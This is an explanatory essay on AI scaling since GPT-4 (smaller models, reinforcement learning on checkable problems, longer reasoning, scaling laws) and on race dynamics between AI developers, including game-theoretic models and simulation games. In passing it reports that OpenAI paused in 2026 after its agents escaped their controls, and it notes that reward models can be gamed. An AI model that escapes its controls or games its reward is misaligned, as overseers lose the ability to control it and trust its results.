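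*Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes academics who say that Amodei wants restrictions to protect Anthropic from cheaper competitors. The restrictions would benefit Anthropic, but Amodei has opposed a ban on open-weight models, even though he admits that a ban would also shield his company from competition.

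In late 2026 the US tightened its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent chips to Chinese companies. Zhipu AI has reportedly delayed its releases as a result. Tom's Hardware estimates that stronger defences against distillation and the loss of rented chips could extend the Chinese lag to nine months. On the Artificial Analysis index, another combined measure of ability, the best Chinese model scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Part of that gap comes from tests recently added to the index, on which Chinese models do worse.

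## From larger models to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Between GPT-1 in 2018 and GPT-4 in 2023, the largest GPT models grew about 15,000-fold in parameters. Then the best models became smaller, and developers put more of their computing into reinforcement learning and into longer reasoning before each answer. Sutskever thinks this shift shows that scaling is nearing its limits. Amodei thinks progress continued steadily through different methods.

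### Smaller models after GPT-4

In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) estimated for Epoch AI that OpenAI's GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion, compared with 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. The companies don't publish these figures, so Erdil inferred them from prices and speeds. A smaller model needs less computation for each token, which makes it faster and cheaper to run.

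| Model | Price per million tokens written | Tokens per second | Estimated parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $60 | not given | 1.8 trillion |
| GPT-4 Turbo | $30 | at most about 55 | not given |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $15 | about 60 | 400 billion |
| GPT-4o | $10 | 100 to 150 | 200 billion |

A lower price alone is weak evidence of a smaller model, because a company can accept a thinner margin to win customers. GPT-4o's speed is harder to explain without a much smaller model. Erdil says his estimate for GPT-4o could be off by a factor of two, and he calls his estimate for Claude a guess.

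His main explanation is the cost of serving users. Scaling laws described how to get the lowest loss for a given training budget, but after ChatGPT a popular model also had to answer millions of people. Under Epoch AI's corrected version of DeepMind's formula, a model half the size of Chinchilla could match its loss by training on about 3.6 trillion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion. Training would take 30 percent more compute, but serving would take half as much per token, so the smaller model would use less compute overall once it had processed about 2.5 trillion tokens for users.

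Erdil thinks OpenAI and Anthropic also distilled these models from larger ones. DeepMind's correction to the scaling law had already shifted compute from parameters to training text, and laboratories were starting to use compute to generate that text. Reasoning also favored smaller models, since a model that writes ten hidden tokens for every visible one has to write quickly. Erdil expected the shrinking to stop soon and gave an 80 percent chance that most of the next generation, due in early 2025, would be larger than GPT-4.

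### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

In late 2024, Bloomberg reported that a large OpenAI model called Orion had fallen short of the company's expectations, and The Information reported similar trouble at Google and Anthropic. Both reports are summarized here from News Anyway's *Are We Approaching Peak AI* (2026), a weak source written by Anthropic's Claude, according to its own disclosure.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Lockwood writes in *GPT 4.5* that the model cost 15 times as much as GPT-4o per input token and 10 times as much per output token. He also quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, who said the company had to train it across several clusters because no single one had enough computing power. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he believes OpenAI found the model worse at coding than a smaller Claude model.

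GPT-4.5 may still have performed about as well as its pre-training compute predicted. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, then extended it to a model with ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 was on or above the trend. But by early 2025, reinforcement learning offered a way to get better results for less money, so even a model that matched the forecast could be a poor investment.

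Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the reduction to new reasoning methods applied after pre-training. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for all later training. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods could match a model's performance with a tenth of the pre-training. In its illustration, a developer spending $2 million on later training could cut pre-training from $200 million to $20 million and get the same performance. The estimate is based on little data, and the saving varies by task.

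OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments, training problems and time, while Anthropic was ahead in coding. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI instead pushed the methods as far as it could on a smaller model, GPT-5, which it released in August 2025.

Although GPT-5's final training run was smaller, OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, according to estimates based on press reports. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or customers.

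### Reinforcement learning on checkable problems

OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train InstructGPT in 2022, with scores from a network trained on people's preferences. For problems with a definite answer, a simple program can do the scoring instead. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the best public description of this method. It explains how DeepSeek trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, from the pre-trained version of DeepSeek-V3.

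In each training step, the model received 32 problems and wrote 16 answers to each, reasoning first and then giving a result. A program checked the results, comparing mathematical answers with the known solution and running code against tests. It also gave credit for putting the reasoning and the result in the right format. The training program then compared each answer with the others to the same problem:

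advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1 point, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer an advantage of 1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. The program then changes the parameters to make every token of the right answers more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely, within limits that keep the model from changing too much at once. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Training therefore needs problems that the model solves on some attempts but not all.

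DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps, which produced about 5.3 million answers. On AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The model's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although nobody had given it examples of this. Accuracy jumped after step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer.

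All this took 100,000 GPU hours, or 3.75 percent of pre-training compute (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*). At the $2 per GPU hour that DeepSeek assumed for V3, it would have cost about $200,000.

The method depended on what the model had already learned in pre-training. DeepSeek's pre-training text included a lot of mathematics and code, and some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this material let the model produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones. R1-Zero's success is therefore not evidence that reinforcement learning could replace pre-training.

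R1-Zero's output was also unpleasant to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added readable examples, a second round of reinforcement learning and rewards based on preferences. AIME accuracy barely changed, at 79.8 percent, but the score on ArenaHard, which tests how well a model answers general requests, rose from 53.6 to 92.3.

Software engineering improved much less because running the tests took too long for large-scale training. No program could reliably score writing, so DeepSeek used a neural network to score the answers. DeepSeek limited this training to a few hundred steps to keep the model from learning to get high scores for bad answers.

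### Longer reasoning

OpenAI presented its first reasoning model, o1, four months before R1. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives o1's scores but not its training method.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | o1, most common of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 74.4% | 83.3% |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science | 50.6% | 77.3% | 78.0% |
| MMLU: exam questions | 88.0% | 90.8% | not given |
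| Codeforces: programming contests | 11th percentile | 89th percentile | not given |

Elsewhere in the post, OpenAI gives GPT-4o's AIME score as 12 percent, but the discrepancy is small compared with the gain of more than 60 points. The gains were largest in mathematics and programming. On some ordinary writing tasks, people did not prefer o1-preview, an early version of o1, to GPT-4o.

According to OpenAI, accuracy rose steadily both with more reinforcement learning and with more computation while answering, known as inference-time compute. A developer can use more inference-time compute by letting the model write a longer chain of reasoning, which it can use to break up a problem or correct a mistake. The developer can also have the model answer many times and take the most common answer. This helps if the right answer comes up more often than any particular wrong one, even if the model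 is usually wrong, but it makes the result worse if one wrong answer is more common than the right one.

OpenAI's o1 solved 93 percent of the AIME problems when the company drew 1,000 answers per problem and chose among them with a trained scoring program. This cut the error rate from 26 to 7 percent but took about a thousand times as much computation per problem. At a programming olympiad, a specially trained version of o1 earned 213 points with the usual 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it earned 362 points, which was above the gold-medal threshold.

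Pre-training is a one-time expense that helps with every later answer, whereas inference-time compute adds to the cost of each question. Spending more on inference suits problems where a better answer is worth a lot, and it gives developers another reason to keep the underlying model small.

### Can developers predict the gains?

Khatri and colleagues, some of whom worked at Meta, spent more than 400,000 GPU hours looking for a scaling law for reinforcement learning. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics and measured R, the share of new problems it solved. An S-shaped curve fitted their results better than a power law:

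R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the share at the start, A is the ceiling, and C is the compute used for reinforcement learning. C_mid is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, ten times C_mid brings 91 percent of the possible gain, and another tenfold increase raises that only to 99 percent. Under Kaplan's power law for pre-training, by contrast, every tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by the same percentage.

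Any percentage score must level off by 100, but the fitted ceiling in these experiments was well below that, with an A of 0.61 for the best method. Small technical choices changed the ceiling. For example, calculating the network's last layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Many other popular adjustments only made the model reach its ceiling sooner, and some methods that looked best in short runs fell behind in long ones. The formula assumes a fixed model and fixed training problems, and a larger model had a higher ceiling.

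To test the curve, Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU hours of a run and accurately predicted performance over the next 50,000. But this forecast covered only a twofold increase in compute, far less than OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss.

Other studies have not yet established an agreed law. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) fitted a power law to models with up to 32 billion parameters and used it to predict the learning efficiency of one with 72 billion. A power law and an S-curve can look alike over the middle of a run, so this study and the S-curve study may disagree less than their formulas suggest. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) examines how to divide a fixed budget between model size, the number and length of attempts, training updates and better scoring. Pre-training involves only a single split, between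 parameters and text. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (October 2026) said the field still lacked a guiding principle for predictable scaling. It found laws that held over a hundredfold increase in compute, but in two video games rather than in language.

Laboratories scaled up reinforcement learning. OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for it when training o3, released in April 2025, as it had for o1. Epoch AI cites an estimate that compute for such training could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, reinforcement learning that started at 1 percent of pre-training compute would match it after eight months. Its growth would then have to slow to the rate at which total training compute grows.

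### What pre-training loss adds to the picture

For several years outsiders could only guess how much of the progress came from pre-training. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures for its models' loss on text and code kept out of training. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. These figures cannot be compared with those in the scaling-law papers, which measured loss on different texts.

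Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law paper and is now Anthropic's chief scientist, replied in December. He compared OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
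| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss but span 22 points on the index. GPT-4.5, with its much larger pre-training run, scored 10 points above GPT-4o and 12 below o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet rose from 130 to 140 with hardly any change in loss. Kaplan had reason to choose these examples, because he was arguing that a limit on pre-training loss would not contain AI risk. Still, the gap between GPT-4o and o3 would be hard to explain by better text prediction.

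In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that, except for GPT-4.5, OpenAI's loss barely changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. It then fell sharply in 2026. Pachocki says that by the time a model reached a loss of about 0.76, it was answering long-standing open questions in mathematics. OpenAI attributes the fall mainly to long-term research and investment in compute. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, suspects that the shape of the loss curve is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. A change in how the models split text into tokens may also have affected the earlier figures.

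Product announcements support the idea that pre-training had revived. In April 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a coming model as "a new pre-train" in Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* and said that people can feel the difference when a model is larger. *The AI Landscape* (Jordamøn, 2026) calls GPT-5.5, released that month, OpenAI's first base model trained from scratch since GPT-4.5. That is hard to reconcile with thezvi's reading of the loss graph, in which the improvement starts with GPT-5.3. GPT-5.5 cost twice as much per token as its predecessor, which would fit a larger model.

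Pre-training can improve without record amounts of compute. Kaplan says most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took much less. That is below Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

### Sutskever's case for new ideas

Sutskever made his argument in November 2025, before most of these gains. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Pre-training needs ever more data, and the supply is finite.
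2. Computers are already so large that a hundredfold increase would improve models but not transform them.
3. Models generalise much worse than people, meaning that they need far more examples and apply what they learn less reliably to new situations.
4. Progress beyond this point therefore needs new ideas more than it needs scale.

Training data is limited, but this has not yet stopped progress. News Anyway estimates the supply of good public text at 10 to 50 trillion tokens, and Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 15.6 trillion. Laboratories can reuse text or generate more. The loss of OpenAI's models kept falling in 2026, and Sutskever himself acknowledged that Google seemed to have found a way to get more out of pre-training.

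The claim about a hundredfold increase is hard to test because he didn't say what would count as a transformation. GPT-4.5 is some evidence for it, at least for pre-training alone. But laboratories change their methods as they scale, so nobody is likely to enlarge an old recipe a hundredfold without changing anything else.

The argument depends mostly on how poorly models generalise. Sutskever told Patel about a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first when the user complains. He compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes brilliant at it but no better at other work. He noted that a teenager learns to drive in about ten hours. Evolution might explain that, since our ancestors needed good vision and movement for millions of years, but it can't easily explain why people learn mathematics and programming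 so well. He inferred that people have a better way of learning than models do.

He also suspects that researchers, without quite meaning to, choose reinforcement-learning tasks that resemble the benchmarks. Models would then score well without being equally useful. o1 provided some early support for this. It did excellently on exams, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* found only modest scores on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to be unlike anything in the training data.

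Sutskever's conclusion follows only if the aim is a system that learns the way people do. Models that learn inefficiently could still become extremely capable with enough training on enough tasks. According to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025), two days after the press described him as declaring the end of scaling, Sutskever clarified that current methods would keep improving without stalling, but that "something important" would still be missing. That is a much weaker claim about the next few years than "age of research" suggests.

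### Amodei's smooth curve and the results of 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei wrote that AI's cognitive abilities had shown "a smooth, unyielding increase" while the public mood changed. He described scaling laws as the observation that adding compute and training tasks makes systems predictably better at almost every measurable cognitive skill. He added that the trend was not certain to continue.

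Lockwood objects that this reinterprets scaling laws the way people reinterpreted Moore's law so that it would still hold. He has a point. The 2020 law predicted the loss of one kind of model trained in one way, while Amodei's version covers whatever methods laboratories use, so it can still hold after any one of them stops producing gains. It describes a trend and, unlike the original law, can't be used to predict what a given amount of compute will achieve.

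It has held up well as a description, though. On Epoch AI's index, the frontier rose by about 10 points a year between GPT-4 and o1, and it has risen by about 14 a year since September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026, 17 points above GPT-5 thirteen months earlier, or about 16 points a year. Benchmarks favour tasks with checkable answers, which are also the easiest to train on, so the index may overstate progress in other kinds of work.

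ARC-AGI-3 tests generalisation more directly. It consists of small interactive environments whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 percent. In September the foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with its standard test software, which treats all developers' models alike. The score was 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's own tools for managing long sessions. The improvement shows that a weakness in generalisation can shrink quickly on a particular test, which is a reason to be careful about citing such a weakness as a lasting limit. It doesn't refute Sutskever, because developers could have trained on similar puzzles in those six months.

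### AI systems doing AI research

Developers have begun to use AI models as researchers as well as programmers. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development work under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings, and the figure does not measure Claude's share of the progress, because a model can lead many routine experiments while people make the few decisions that matter most.

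If this automation had doubled the speed of progress, Epoch AI's index should have been rising by nearly 30 points a year. It has been rising by 14 to 16, which shows no sustained doubling. The index lags because models released in September 2026 reflect research done months earlier, when Claude led much less of the work. More research also doesn't speed up progress proportionally if experiments have to wait for chips.

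Amodei wrote in January that AI-written code was already speeding up Anthropic's work substantially, and that a generation of AI might build the next one on its own within one to two years. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI attributes its pre-training gains only partly to automation, though AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. Pachocki thinks AI-driven research could bring a flood of basic advances in pre-training as early as 2027. Both men lead companies that would benefit if investors believed them, but both also presented the prospect as a danger.

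### A new phase or a new form of scaling?

The years from 2024 to 2026 look more like a new form of scaling than a new age of research. Researchers did find a new method, and it took fairly little compute at first. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used less than a twentieth of the compute of its pre-training, and Sutskever remarked that o1 was not the most compute-heavy project in the world. But once the method worked, laboratories scaled it up tenfold within months, much as OpenAI had scaled up GPT-2. Total spending on compute kept growing throughout, and in 2026 larger base models came back as well.

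Reinforcement learning did change research practice in one respect, by leaving more room for judgement and trial and error than the recipe of 2020 did. With pre-training, a developer could use nearly all the text available and mainly had to decide how large a model to train. With reinforcement learning, Sutskever told Patel, companies have whole teams creating new tasks, and they have to decide which tasks to create and how to score them. These choices make the return on the next billion dollars of compute harder to forecast.

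## Race dynamics: what the claim says and how well it fits

Laboratories kept raising their spending from 2024 to 2026, although the returns had become harder to forecast. One explanation is that each feared what its rivals would do if it slowed down. People often call AI development a race for this reason, but the word covers several claims, some much better supported than others.

### What counts as race dynamics

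In a race dynamic, each developer moves faster or takes less care because it expects its rivals to do so. This is hard to test because it is a claim about causes. A quick release is not enough evidence, since a company may hurry to please customers or investors even without rivals. There must also be reason to think the company would have acted differently if it had expected its rivals to be slower or more careful.

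Speed and care can also change separately. Google plainly sped up after ChatGPT, but it is less clear that it became less careful.

Ordinary commercial competition usually benefits customers. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a price war. The companies would all earn more if they kept their prices up, but each gains by cutting its own. This is a collective action problem, in which everyone in a group would be better off cooperating but each member has a reason not to. The public benefits from a price war because prices fall, but it loses if companies cut safety work instead, since much of the harm can fall on people who never bought the product.

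A patent race ends when the first company to finish gets a legal monopoly. GPT-3 gave OpenAI no such monopoly, and DeepMind soon followed with Gopher. Askell and colleagues, who were all at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, think AI development may be a perpetual race, in which companies try to stay ahead of one another with no finish line. It can still be what they call a "winner takes more" race, in which the company that comes first gains more than the one that comes second.

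In an arms race between states, each side builds weapons because the other side's weapons threaten it, and no higher authority can make either stop. Companies, by contrast, are subject to governments, and a company that falls behind usually loses money rather than its physical security. The two kinds of race can merge if a government comes to see its companies' models as a source of military power.

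### The argument for a race to the bottom

The claim that matters most for safety is that competition leads developers to take less care than they themselves would like. It depends on four premises:

1. Being first brings much larger gains than being second.
2. Taking care costs time.
3. Rivals are close behind.
4. No one can make all the developers take care.

If all four are true, a developer that is careful on its own falls behind without making the world much safer, because a less careful one reaches the same capabilities first.

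Being first brings real advantages, but they are easy to exaggerate. Askell and colleagues point out that an early company can keep its methods secret, make it hard for customers to switch, and secure scarce chips and researchers. But a later company can learn from the leader's research and enter the market knowing more about what customers and regulators want. Some of the business studies they cite find that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. Anthropic released Claude three and a half months after ChatGPT and still reached $17 billion in quarterly revenue by late 2026. On Epoch AI's index, the median leading model lost first place after about seven weeks, so being first with any single model cannot be worth much by itself.

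The premise would be much stronger if one system could put its owner years ahead. The owner might then use it to undermine competitors before customers or courts could react. Askell and colleagues treat such a leap as a hypothesis. Automated AI research might produce one, but it has not visibly done so yet.

There is better evidence that care takes time. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the monitoring OpenAI introduced in August 2026 has a compute overhead of about 20 percent. Training compute for frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, and at that rate a 20 percent increase takes six weeks, nearly as long as the median model stayed in first place. The comparison is rough, because a company can pay for monitoring without taking chips away from training. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for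 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman also said in September that shifting focus to safety would have a downside, though he thought it worth accepting.

Carelessness can also slow a company down. OpenAI's pauses in the summer and autumn of 2026 followed incidents in which its agents had escaped their controls, so better controls might have prevented some of the delay. Some safety work also improves the product, as training on human preferences did for InstructGPT. These benefits are compatible with a race to the bottom, which requires only that a company that has already done the safety work that pays for itself could go faster by spending its next dollar on something else.

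The premise that rivals are close is the best supported of the four. American laboratories overtake one another within weeks, and Chinese developers are roughly half a year behind. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues, however, that racing makes opponents more likely to race too, so a leader that speeds up to escape its followers may end up no further ahead. Followers also learn from the leader's models, by copying their abilities or training on their answers, so the leader creates some of the pressure it feels.

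Askell and colleagues say it is hard to bind every developer with regulation because regulators need detailed knowledge of the technology and a company can move to a country with looser rules. They also argue that drug companies, which gain a lot from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and market pressure have raised the minimum level of safety they can get away with.

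Governments have begun to do the same for AI. OpenAI has published a framework explaining how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers how the company assesses and mitigates risks such as cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. These measures weaken the claim that nobody can bind the companies, but rules about assessing risks leave a company largely free to decide how fast it develops AI.

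### How much safety a leader can afford

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned the argument into a small mathematical model of a contest to build the first very powerful AI. It was written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, years before anyone was selling large language models.

Each team in the model has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so safety slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

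Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower has two options:

- It can overtake by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. It then wins, and its expected payoff is just under s − Δ.
- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth 1 − e to the follower, so its expected payoff is s × (1 − e).

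Overtaking pays only if s − Δ is greater than s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. To keep the follower from trying, the leader therefore has to stay at or below this level:

highest safety the leader can afford = Δ/e

If Δ is greater than e, the leader can choose complete safety. With a lead of 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader's safety limit, Δ/e, is 0.4. At that level, the follower would have to cut its safety to 0.2 to win. Winning would then be worth 0.2, the same as letting the leader win (0.4 × 0.5). If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the follower would overtake, because winning would be worth just under 0.3 and holding back only 0.25. At e = 1, the leader's success is worth nothing to the follower, and the limit falls to 0.2. The chance of disaster at the limit is 60 percent when e = 0.5 and 80 percent when e = 1. Armstrong and colleagues state the Δ/e result without these steps,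 but the algebra agrees with it.

The most capable team always wins in this version of the model. It gives up safety only to stop others from overtaking it, so a race can be dangerous even if the order of the competitors never changes.

### More teams and more information

The paper also calculates the risk when teams know less. In one case, each team knows its own capability but not the others'. In another, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The paper describes this second case as close to the real situation in 2013, because researchers knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build.

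The calculation for teams that know nothing is short. There are n teams, and their capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/μ. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that event the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster, so the expected loss is ε/n. The two are equal when

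s = μ / (e × n)

Safety therefore falls as teams or enmity increase. It rises with μ, because when capabilities differ widely a team gains little by cutting corners.

The table gives the chance of disaster from the paper's formulas with μ = 1.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
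| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

Adding teams raises the risk in every row. When capabilities are public, the risk rises because the best two teams are likely to be closer together. The average gap between them is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. The paper reports an exception when teams know only their own capability and μ is large. Only weak teams take risks then, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. With e = 0.5 and μ = 4, the risk falls from 4.7 percent with two teams to 4.0 percent with five.

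In the model, it is never less safe for teams to know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, than to know more. A team that knows a rival is just behind can see exactly how much safety it has to give up, whereas a team that knows nothing has less reason to take the risk. But more information does not always increase the danger. With two teams and e = 0.5, the race is safer when everyone's capability is public than when each team knows only its own. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can undermine trust and make agreements harder to reach. So the model does not settle whether benchmarks and public rankings, which show each laboratory how close its rivals are, make the race safer or more dangerous.

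### What the model assumes

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a disaster in this model is equally bad for every team. That assumption fits a global catastrophe, but it fits a smaller accident less well, because the company responsible would probably lose customers and face lawsuits while its rivals carried on. *To regulate or not* (2019) models the opposite extreme, in which careless developers move faster and avoid the cost of precautions, but each alone bears the risk it takes. A developer has more reason to be careful if only its own mistakes can hurt it than if it would suffer from a rival's mistake anyway.

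*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result than Armstrong and colleagues. Its players deploy early as if the risk did not exist, however large the shared catastrophe would be, because a developer cannot escape the disaster by waiting if a rival is about to deploy something equally dangerous. In Armstrong's model, the follower holds back when the leader is careful enough, because overtaking would replace a safer winner with a less safe one. How much the fear of disaster restrains a race depends on what each developer expects its rival to do.

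The other weak point is enmity, which nobody can measure. OpenAI's founders seem to have started with a fair amount of it, since Altman's case for the company in 2015 was that someone other than Google should build AI first. In November 2026 Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that they wanted many companies to succeed, rather than "a race in which one company should emerge as the sole winner" (quoted in People Matters, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*). If they meant it, enmity has fallen at OpenAI. But public statements are easy to make, and a company that says it does not mind losing may behave differently when it is about to lose.

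Real laboratories also compete repeatedly, with each model a new round. A laboratory that breaks a promise in one round can expect its rivals to remember that in the next. The teams in Armstrong's model compete only once, so they have nothing to gain from a reputation for being careful.

### What makes cooperation more likely

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety:

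- They trust one another.
- They all gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
- A company loses little if it cooperates and the others do not.
- A company gains little by breaking ranks while the others cooperate.
- They all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

Each of these can change without any company becoming more altruistic. Independent inspection could increase trust, for example, and a legal penalty could reduce the gain from breaking ranks. In November 2026, OpenAI complained about its exposure to loss. It had paused in September while others were free to continue, and it cited the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The complaint is plausible, but it also served OpenAI's interest, because a company that has already paused benefits if its rivals then have to follow the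 same rules.

OpenAI's summary of the paper, *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), lists four ways to improve the odds of cooperation: communicating risks and benefits, working together on technical problems, being more transparent, and giving developers incentives to meet standards. Companies could do all of this and still compete on research and products while agreeing on a minimum level of care, as carmakers do when they all fit the same safety equipment.

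To study a bad case, the paper mostly treats companies as if they cared only about profit, but it rejects this as a description of real companies and warns that the assumption can be self-fulfilling. The same applies to talk of a race, because a manager who is convinced that every rival will cut corners has a reason to do so first.

### What happened in simulation games

Formal models leave out how people behave under pressure. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 sessions of a role-playing game called Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Players usually formed four teams, two for the US and Chinese governments and two for technology companies. In each turn, the teams chose political actions and divided their research effort without knowing what the others had chosen. At the end,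 a dice roll usually decided whether the most advanced AI was safe.

When all research was public, the companies almost always began to race. Company teams stressed the importance of safety to governments but often gave it low priority themselves. Some ignored it until the last turns or tried to get governments to pay for it. In almost every session, when a team was about to deploy the most powerful kind of AI, the facilitator explicitly offered it the chance to wait. Imminent safety concerns never led a team to do so.

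Only a few sessions produced a deal to slow down or to build the system jointly, and usually at least one team broke it. But at least one team championed safety in almost every session, and sessions in which players paused before reaching the most advanced systems often ended better.

These results are suggestive, but they can't show how likely a race is in reality. The facilitators designed the game, ran it, judged the players' moves and wrote the paper from their own recollections. They completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Most players came from social circles interested in AI strategy or AI risk, mainly in Britain. The designers also deliberately made AI progress faster than they expected it to be, and gave each team conditions for winning.

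The game left out some things that matter particularly for language models. The company teams were giants such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Tencent, so start-ups like OpenAI and Anthropic appeared only as outside events. The game also ended soon after deployment, so a team that released an unsafe system never had to face angry customers or a court. The players had nothing real to lose. It is still notable that so many players who knew about the risks went ahead.

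### Shorter testing and rival clauses

How real companies behave is better evidence, though it can often be interpreted in more than one way. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4. By April 2025, according to The Decoder, it had reportedly shortened its safety reviews significantly. Competition could explain this, but so could a change in what OpenAI was releasing. The company said that month that it could now improve models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs", and it was building automated tests to keep up. A small update may need less testing than a new model, but automated tests could also miss problems that people would find with more time, and the length of a review does not show which happened.

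OpenAI made that remark in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), an announcement of new rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The same announcement contains the clearest written link between one company's safeguards and another's conduct. If another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements", OpenAI wrote. It attached four conditions:

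- It would first "rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed".
- It would publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It would assess that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It would "still keep safeguards at a level more protective".

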